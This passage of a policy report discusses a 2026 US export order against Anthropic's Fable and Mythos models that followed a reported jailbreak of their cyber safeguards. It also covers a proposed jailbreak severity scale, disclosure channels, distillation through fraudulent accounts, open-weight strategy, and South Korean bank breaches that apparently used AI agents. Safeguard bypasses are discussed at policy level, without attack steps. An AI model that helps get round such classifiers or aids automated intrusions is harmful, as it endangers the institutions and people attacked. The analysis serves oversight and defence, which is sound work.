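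Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised on international export controls for security tools, read the Amazon report and found that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic had brought her in, so she wasn't neutral. But nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

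The signatories went further than the Amazon report, arguing that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. This is hard to reconcile with the position of Anthropic, which had kept Mythos from the public because of those abilities and still described it as better at exploitation than any other model. The narrower argument, that this bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, is easier to defend.

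### The government's reasons

Officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards. They told Axios that Mythos had set a new bar, that other companies' models didn't surpass it, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, a partial bypass matters even if its first result is unremarkable, because someone could extend the bypass. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials also disputed Anthropic's description of the result, saying the workaround had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The government has not published evidence for this claim, which both Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's reading of the report contradict.

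They also complained about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks said the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in the first call and that the company had never refused to fix the jailbreak. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei was reachable. An official said Anthropic had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while the company's side said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

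A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). If so, Fable's classifiers were only part of the problem, and the weaker models' results don't address the suspected access. But the source could not say which group it was or how it gained access, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their talks about the order.

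In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI makes such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to for an is-informed letter.

Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could still think the safeguards are too weak for a model as capable as Mythos, but it has not published an assessment that would let anyone check.

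Some critics suspected that the administration issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that export limits on frontier models may sometimes be justified, cited the administration's open hostility to the company and asked whether security concerns were really behind the order. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The timing fits both explanations, and the documents made public so far don't show which is correct.

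### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

The false alarms occur because Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The company keeps this "safety margin" so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still produces something harmless. Fable 5 already had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and security workers had joked about its refusals on launch day. Anthropic used the new classifier to block the technique within weeks, as Sacks had said it should, but the fix made the model less useful for legitimate work, as Moussouris had warned any fix would.

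The company also made several promises to the government:

- Designated agencies will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its threat reports before publishing them.
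- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other labs on a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Much of this extends testing that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic's choice was arguably not wholly free, because it had lost its best products for more than two weeks. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path in Executive Order 14409.

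Work on the industry standard has moved slowly. By mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the June dispute was about words. Officials and Anthropic both used "jailbreak", but nobody had an agreed way to say how bad one was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

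1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker models.
2. Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

In the draft that Anthropic published after restoring Fable, the scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance when no fix is expected, but they can't lower it.

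Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have ranked as serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

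If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would also land at or near the bottom of the scale. The company designed the scale during a dispute in which it was making that same argument, so an official might understandably want someone else to do the scoring. The score for a given jailbreak of an American model also falls as freely downloadable models improve, even if the jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as before. That is reasonable for deciding whether to pull a product, because withdrawing it would no longer keep much from attackers, but the scale can't measure how dangerous the whole field has become.

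In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. A shared scale would give officials and labs a starting point, but it would not stop Commerce from acting on a low-scoring jailbreak.

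Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It doesn't pay them, but they don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can publish once they and the company agree on the timing. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls this much more transparent than usual, but says it should also cover other dangers, such as biological weapons.

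### Who bore the cost

The order targeted foreign nationals, but American customers lost access the same evening. Anthropic's other models remained available, so most users could switch to Opus 4.8. This was a nuisance for people chatting in the app, but businesses that had built Fable into their products had more to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every place their software called the suspended models, including tools that switch automatically to the newest version and outside services that might still route requests there. They also had to check whether the replacement met their promises to customers and the rules of their sector. Companies with foreign staff had to work out who could access the models.

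Security teams that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access to it for at least two weeks. Selected US organisations regained it first, after 14 days. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the wider group of Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The general public regained access to Fable after 19 days.

Programmers still get the extra false alarms now that the order has ended. Anthropic also still keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it detect jailbreaks. It adopted this policy at launch and admits that it is unpopular. A company that handles confidential material may mind the data retention more than a two-week outage.

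House members wanted to know how customers could anticipate the next order. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked Commerce what criteria it used for restoring access, who made the decision, and whether any general control would go through public rulemaking.

### Limits the labs set themselves

American labs restricted foreign users before the Commerce Department did. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where they offer service, and neither list includes China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024.

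A country block depends mostly on where a request appears to come from, so a Chinese company could get around it by buying access through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this gap on paper by barring any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, wherever the organisation operates. It said Chinese law could compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to train rival models. A startup with a large Chinese shareholder may therefore be ineligible for Claude even if its offices and staff are in California.

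OpenAI has relied more on identity checks. Since 2025 it has required organisations to submit a government-issued ID before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. The requirement makes it harder to open accounts in bulk, but it doesn't show who ultimately reads the answers, because a verified customer can pass them on.

### Accusations of distillation

These limits are partly meant to prevent competitors from distilling American models. The complaint is about distilling another company's models against its terms of service, usually through false accounts, and not about labs distilling their own models, which is routine.

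In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access restrictions. In April the White House science office said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running large campaigns to distil American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

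China's embassy in Washington rejected the White House accusation. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This explanation is plausible, since such text is common online, but it would not account for the direct questioning of Claude that Anthropic later alleged.

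Anthropic is well placed to know what happened on its own service, and its figures are specific enough to take seriously. But outsiders can't inspect the account records, and Anthropic has only partly described how it linked accounts to particular labs. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they helped. A lab could learn more from 150,000 well-chosen answers about reasoning than from millions used to test its own product. The public evidence doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of the Chinese labs' own research.

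The American labs responded by doing more to detect the activity. Anthropic built classifiers that look for patterns of bulk extraction, tightened checks on the types of account the campaigns had abused, and shared technical signs of the activity with other labs and cloud providers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list includes a brief on adversarial distillation dated 23 February 2026, the day Anthropic made its accusations.

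The country blocks clearly didn't keep everyone out. Anthropic already barred use from China when, by its own count, the three labs held their 16 million exchanges. The blocks probably made copying slower and more expensive, and they gave Anthropic grounds to close the accounts, but it can count only the campaigns it caught. Ownership rules work better against companies that want a contract, an invoice and technical support than against a lab prepared to use false names, so they most burden legitimate businesses with Chinese owners.

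## Why American labs publish or withhold model weights

Several American companies give away model weights, which seems at odds with closing thousands of accounts to stop rivals from copying a model. What else these companies sell explains most of their decisions to publish or withhold weights.

### What publishing earns and what it costs

A lab that publishes its weights lets other companies host the model and charge less than the lab does. Competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model, and only the lab has training costs to recover.

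A lab that publishes a model's weights can also no longer monitor or withdraw the model, and removing the built-in safeguards can be cheap. Doing so for one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

Publishing weights lets a lab reach customers who won't or can't send their data to someone else's machines. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told IT Brew that open models mostly attract heavily regulated businesses, such as banks and healthcare companies, and businesses whose AI products have enough traffic for running costs to matter. Outside developers also improve the model for free by adapting it to particular jobs, writing tools for it and reporting its faults. People who have built tools and adaptations around one family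 of models tend to adopt its next release, and Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a supplier's real power comes from this repeat adoption.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't directly pay for its training. The money has to come from something sold alongside the model, such as chips, cloud computing or advertising. What a company sells predicts fairly well which models it publishes. A chipmaker gains when models get cheaper and more people run them, while a company that mainly sells access to its own model loses.

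### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI mainly sells access to its models, and it published no large language model weights between GPT-2 and August 2025. At the end of January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In March he announced that OpenAI would release one. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, gave commercial reasons, saying that startups and developers had asked for models they could customise, run on their own premises and use with full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

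heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that OpenAI postponed the release of its open models in July over security concerns. On 5 August, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It rated the larger model's performance close to that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had been selling since April. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched its best model, GPT-5, as a closed commercial product.

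OpenAI described the release in openly political terms, writing of encouraging people to build AI "on American rails" and of "democratic rails" for the next generation of infrastructure. Built In noted at the time that President Trump had also called on American developers to open up more of their models. He had made the same case in his AI Action Plan 13 days before the release.

But the plan can't have prompted a decision that Altman had announced four months earlier. The claim that government pressure produced gpt-oss is grade 4, an inference from timing, and the timing mostly counts against it. No order or acknowledged request has come to light. Competition with China is a better-supported motive, because Altman said that month that he hadn't wanted the world to build mostly on Chinese open models, though his reasons could be commercial as well as patriotic. Fortune (2025) also quoted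 him as wanting to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible".

### Meta, Google, Nvidia and Thinking Machines

Meta, which earns its money from advertising, published the weights of its Llama models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that this didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to AI wasn't its business. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. Sharma points out that the Llama licence still contains a restrictive commercial clause.

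A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing the safety risks of superintelligence. Its next major model, Muse Spark, was released closed in April 2026. Politics is a poor explanation for this change. Zuckerberg published his warning a week after the Action Plan had urged American companies to release open models, and the government had nothing obvious to offer Meta for closing its own. Besides its stated safety concerns, Meta may have wanted to sell the results of the enormous sums it was by then spending on AI, though that is a guess.

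Since February 2024, Google has published the weights of its small Gemma models while keeping its Gemini models closed, though both are built with the same research. Gemma can run on modest hardware, and developers who start with it may later pay for Gemini or Google's cloud. Google began this almost a year before R1 alarmed policymakers in Washington, so there is no good evidence that politics caused it.

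Nvidia has the plainest reasons to publish model weights, as it does with its Nemotron family. It profits when anyone runs almost any model, because most models run on its chips. Sharma calls Nvidia the "revealing exception" among American companies because it makes deals that its peers avoid, with foreign governments that want AI under their own control. Chinese open models could also threaten Nvidia's chip sales. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and if developers everywhere adopted such models, some might eventually buy those chips too. Politics matters a great deal to Nvidia, but the best-documented pressure over open weights is pressure the company has put on the government.

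Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling in 2026. The startup already sold a service for customising open-weight models, so releasing its own should bring in business. It had no large closed product that an open release could undercut. Washington was asking for American alternatives to Chinese models that year, but any connection to Inkling's release is again a grade 4 inference.

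The commercial explanation is at least as good as the political one in all five cases. The 2026 orders and acknowledged requests concerned access to closed models.

### The letter against "premature restrictions"

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. According to Sharma, independent measures put the model within one generation of the leading American models. Between the announcement and the release of the weights, reports spread that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and the American industry organised against any such limits.

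The open letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies among the first signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, and reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. Meta also signed. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

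The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help startups and researchers get computing power, datasets and testing tools. It argues that open weights let a business use a cheap model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems, and that they prevent customers from being locked in to one provider. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic's customers had experienced such a failure six weeks earlier, when they lost Fable 5 in one evening. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, considers that episode a good reason for the industry to worry about what the government might do next.

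The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also expect a large community of researchers to find and fix more problems than one company could, as happened with open-source software.

Open-weight models are only partly comparable to open-source software. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights in the same way. Developers also usually release these models without the training data. Outsiders can still test an open-weight model thoroughly, which is valuable, but repairing it is harder than repairing software, and nobody can make people who downloaded the old version install the new one.

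The letter also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and calls for the government to address unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures. This surprised Willison, and OpenAI's signature is notable because the company had complained to Congress about DeepSeek five months earlier. OpenAI risked little else by signing. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Google still depend on the closed-model business that Anthropic was left to defend.

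### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Some people accused it of wanting a ban on open-weight AI to protect its sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated" for one (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

Amodei makes a good argument against a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether American businesses use that government's open models doesn't affect this risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that the lab trains in secret and gives to the army. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse a model, but they are unlikely to obey a ban.

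Amodei thinks open-weight models, wherever they come from, may be riskier than closed models because it is hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use. In his statement, Anthropic asks for three measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and small startups, would be exempt.

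Amodei and the letter's signatories mainly disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories discuss software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it quickly. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. Both could be right about their own example, which supports his proposal to test for each danger separately before release.

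However, mandatory testing would constrain open-weight developers more than closed ones. If a closed model fails, its developer can add classifiers, restrict the riskiest functions to approved customers and sell the rest, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on those measures after release, so it would have to retrain the model or keep it private. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer, and if those methods work, the difference would shrink. He also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so it would need China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China also has an interest in preventing them.

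### The South Korean bank breaches

Both sides gained a real case to argue about on 30 September, when news emerged that hackers had broken into several South Korean financial institutions, apparently with the help of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). President Lee Jae-myung said AI had made it possible to hack "with ease even without specialized skills", according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026).

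By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The records included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which South Koreans use as proof of identity. Regulators had found no sign that the hackers obtained account or card numbers. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of its customers were affected, and Hana Bank reported 89.

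CrowdStrike, an American security company that had signed the July letter, investigated and concluded that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It also concluded that the attacker had mainly used a DeepSeek model to run a Chinese-made tool for automated security testing. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) adds that the attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and an American model, xAI's Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The attacker's identity remained unverified, and police had not established whether it was one person or a group.

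The two House committees call South Korea "an early warning" in their November report. The breaches support Amodei's general worry, since a cheap and widely available model seems to have helped someone attack many institutions within days. They are weaker evidence about open weights in particular. Even when a model's weights are public, a provider that rents out the model online has some chance to notice an attacker and cut off the account. Only a self-hosted copy removes that chance completely. An American ban on Chinese models also would not have stopped an attacker who was probably outside the United States and had access to Grok.

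The comparison also depends on the banks' own defences. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing security updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. Some of these attacks might have succeeded with older tools, though perhaps not as many in so short a time.

South Korea's response partly supports the letter. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission told parliament there was "no choice but to use AI" for defence. His agency was considering loosening the rules that separate banks' networks from the outside, so that banks could use external AI services to find their own weaknesses. Regulators had been discussing this since June, but the hackers didn't have to wait for a decision.

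### How the review framework treats open models

The administration had taken a position on open weights in August, before the breaches. Its unpublished framework for reviewing powerful models says that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The evidence for this wording, and for everything else known about the text, is grade 3.

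Part of the reason is practical. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework is a way for companies to cooperate before release and "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's family of models. Chinese labs do not care whether the US government approves of them. The administration was separately considering other measures against Chinese models.

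Critics noted that, as a side effect, an American lab with a powerful closed model may have to wait for a review while a Chinese lab with a similar open model doesn't. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, said this could help Chinese companies, which is "probably not what" the administration wants. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American labs dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

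People who know the text say it covers only closed models. If they are right, an American lab could avoid review by publishing its weights, even though open-weight models are the one kind that a government must examine before release for the review to be useful. This gap has mattered little so far because no American lab has published a model as capable as the closed ones under review. It would matter if American labs released the stronger open models that the US government says it wants.

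### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress has considered encouraging such models. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)*. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) includes the bill on the agenda, and the subcommittee passed it on 1 September.

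*Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) describes a bill that would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those obstacles. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, inaccuracy, weak safeguards, help with weapons, and risks to personal and business data. It would publish its findings and compare the adoption, cost, capabilities and performance of those models with those of American ones. A model would count as American only if it came from US persons and not from a company that an adversary controls.

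Nothing described here would ban Chinese models or pay for American ones. The comparison is probably the most useful part for developers, who now have to rely on vendors' claims and their own tests.

The subcommittee vote is the latest reported step. The bill still needs to pass the full committee and both chambers and get the president's signature before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or it will lapse. Its prospects look poor, because by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and Evans's bill was a stage behind them.

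### Whether an American open model can compete

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee concluded in November that no American open-weight model is good and cheap enough to compete with the Chinese ones. Both committees want the federal government to help build one, so this conclusion supports their case, but people with different interests describe the same gap. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs the global default for open weights. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the software company Tanium, told IT Brew that Chinese open models "tend to perform better", although she wasn't sure she wanted to offer them to her customers.

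Kaur's company was evaluating Inkling and found it on a par with closed models for some tasks, so American open models may already be good enough for developers with narrow needs. The shortage is among the most capable models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b to a small model from April 2025, which is old for this industry. According to the House report, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, ahead of every American one.

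This evidence consists of a buyer's impression, political findings and a result for one skill. It is enough to doubt that an American model leads on both quality and price. But a developer can't use it to tell how far behind the American models are for a given task, because it doesn't include prices and current scores on the same tests for Inkling, Nemotron, gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted about 20 labs releasing high-quality models in each country in November 2025, but many of the American labs released smaller models under stricter licences, which reduced their influence. Sharma says this is because American labs "treat open models as a side project". That is unsurprising, since the companies that can afford to train a frontier model mostly expect to recover the cost by selling access to it.

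Proposals to change this are meant to lower the risk of publishing or the cost of training. The Manhattan Institute wants a legal safe harbour for American open-weight models. In November two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A safe harbour would help labs that want to publish but fear legal consequences, though it wouldn't give OpenAI or Anthropic a reason to publish the weights of their best-selling models.

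## Why Chinese labs publish weights and why Beijing may limit it

The Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax sell access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but in 2025 they also let anyone download their flagship models. Alibaba, a far larger company, did the same with much of its Qwen family. These labs had fewer foreign customers to lose than the American labs did.

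### What a latecomer gains

Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, but it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. Programmers abroad gradually found that Kimi was good at coding and cheap, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 was on the front page of The New York Times. Individual researchers at Chinese labs have a similar motive. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, they see open releases as a way to earn credibility in the global AI community.

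Publishing weights also helps Chinese labs reach companies that distrust their services. Some foreign companies won't send confidential data to any outside service, let alone one run by a Chinese company, but they may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines. Moonshot loses no sales by giving these companies the weights, because they would not have bought access from it anyway.

Chinese labs also publish weights because they have limited access to chips. Labs need chips to answer customers' requests as well as to train models, and US export controls limit what Chinese labs can buy. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when K3 came out because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. Because K3's weights are public, American cloud companies can host it on their own chips. Luong cites estimates that four large American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on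 AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China was $98 billion. xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

Alibaba is less short of computing power than the startups, and it owns China's leading cloud business. Its position is closer to Google's, because a developer who starts with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026) says this is the general plan among Chinese developers.

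Outsiders also improve the models. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Alibaba's engineers can study all of them for free.

Finally, Chinese labs have to keep up with each other. More than a dozen Chinese organisations release strong open models, and a restrictive licence makes a model less attractive when a rival's is free to use. In 2024 Alibaba limited some Qwen 2.5 models to research, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. A year later both labs were releasing better models under standard licences with almost no conditions.

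### The argument that openness is a state strategy

Chinese policy favoured open AI before most of these releases. Luong traces the goal of an open research system less reliant on foreign technology to the national AI plan of 2017. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI+ Initiative, which organised AI policy around widespread adoption and set targets for industry, public services and international cooperation. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party quote the State Council as wanting an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

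The two committees conclude that Beijing is using open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. In their account, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the labs bear heavy losses while they offer models at prices American companies struggle to match. Foreign businesses then build products on these models, and the terms get worse once the models are expensive to replace. The committees compare this to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap telecoms equipment American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

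Their most striking evidence is that researchers at a Chinese state academy described the approach as combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This shows that some people close to the state see dependence as an advantage, but not that anyone instructed a lab to create it. The State Council's wish for international influence is even weaker evidence, because the Trump administration also hoped, in its AI Action Plan, that American open models would become global standards.

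Luong's *Two Loops* makes a different strategic argument, based on two feedback loops that improve Chinese AI. The first is digital. Free and cheap models attract users, whose modifications and feedback help the labs make better models, which attract more users. The second is physical. Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt the cheap models, and their operations generate data that isn't available online, which improves the next generation of industrial AI. Luong argues that American chip controls slow the first loop but do little about the second, because a factory can run an efficient open model without the most advanced chips.

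The first loop is incomplete when the users are abroad. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba no data, and Alibaba learns from that company's work only if the company publishes something. The second loop works without foreign users, so it gives Beijing a good reason to want cheap open models in Chinese factories but less reason to give them to American startups.

### Which explanation fits better

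The order of events suggests that the labs began publishing for commercial reasons. DeepSeek released R1, Baidu abandoned its closed strategy and Moonshot published Kimi K2, all before the State Council issued the AI+ Initiative. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but isn't the only cause and isn't guaranteed to continue. Even Luong, writing for a congressional commission wary of China, leaves open whether Chinese openness is a real strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity.

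A lab can publish a model to win customers while officials approve for their own reasons, but the two explanations lead to different expectations. If Beijing were mainly trying to create dependence, it should want the labs to keep publishing their best models until foreign customers would find it hard to switch. Labs that were mainly looking for business should start charging once enough customers want their models, whatever Beijing prefers.

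In 2026 several labs started charging for models or closing them, and officials discussed limiting foreign access while foreign use was still growing. Both developments fit the commercial explanation more easily. The House committees interpret them as the next stage of the strategy, in which China exploits the dependence it has built. That is possible, but if both generous and strict terms count as evidence for the strategy, it is hard to say what would count against it.

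### Closed flagships and stricter licences

Alibaba now withholds the weights of some of its best models. It has offered its most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud, according to Interconnected. BestHub, a technology site, lists Qwen 3.6-Plus as available to customers through an API but not for download.

Moonshot still publishes the weights of its flagship model, but later and with more conditions. For 11 days in July 2026, K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service. The delay did little harm to developers who host models themselves, and it let Moonshot sell K3 to the first wave of customers without competition, as far as its supply of chips allowed.

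The licence was the bigger change. Moonshot AI had asked large commercial users of Kimi K2 only to display the model's name. It kept that condition for K3 and added one for companies that sell access to models, which the licence calls "Model as a Service" businesses. If such a company and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million combined over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

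The old clause's display rule applies to products that earn $20 million in a month, whereas the new clause applies to companies that earn $20 million in a year from any source. Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. A company that uses K3 only for internal work should still pay nothing.

MiniMax went further with M2.7. According to BestHub, the licence allows free use only for non-commercial purposes such as research and personal experiments. Any commercial use, even by a small business, requires MiniMax's written permission, and this includes selling a product built on a modified copy. BestHub is a secondary source, so a company considering M2.7 should read the licence itself.

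| Model | Who has to do something | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 | No size threshold | Follow a standard permissive licence (MIT for R1, Apache 2.0 for Qwen3) |
| Kimi K2 | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or over $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K2" prominently |
| Kimi K3 | Commercial products above the same thresholds | Display "Kimi K3" prominently |
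| Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access with over $20 million in total revenue, including affiliates, in any 12 months | Sign a separate agreement before any commercial use |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Any commercial user | Get written permission and display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | Everyone | Use the API, because there are no weights to download |

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". The distinction is also useful to buyers, because anyone can download K3 and M2.7, but a business can no longer assume that it may use them.

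The labs had ordinary financial reasons for all this. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was expensive to train. Shareholders will also want revenue. Moonshot expects to go public, and MiniMax already has, raising $619 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

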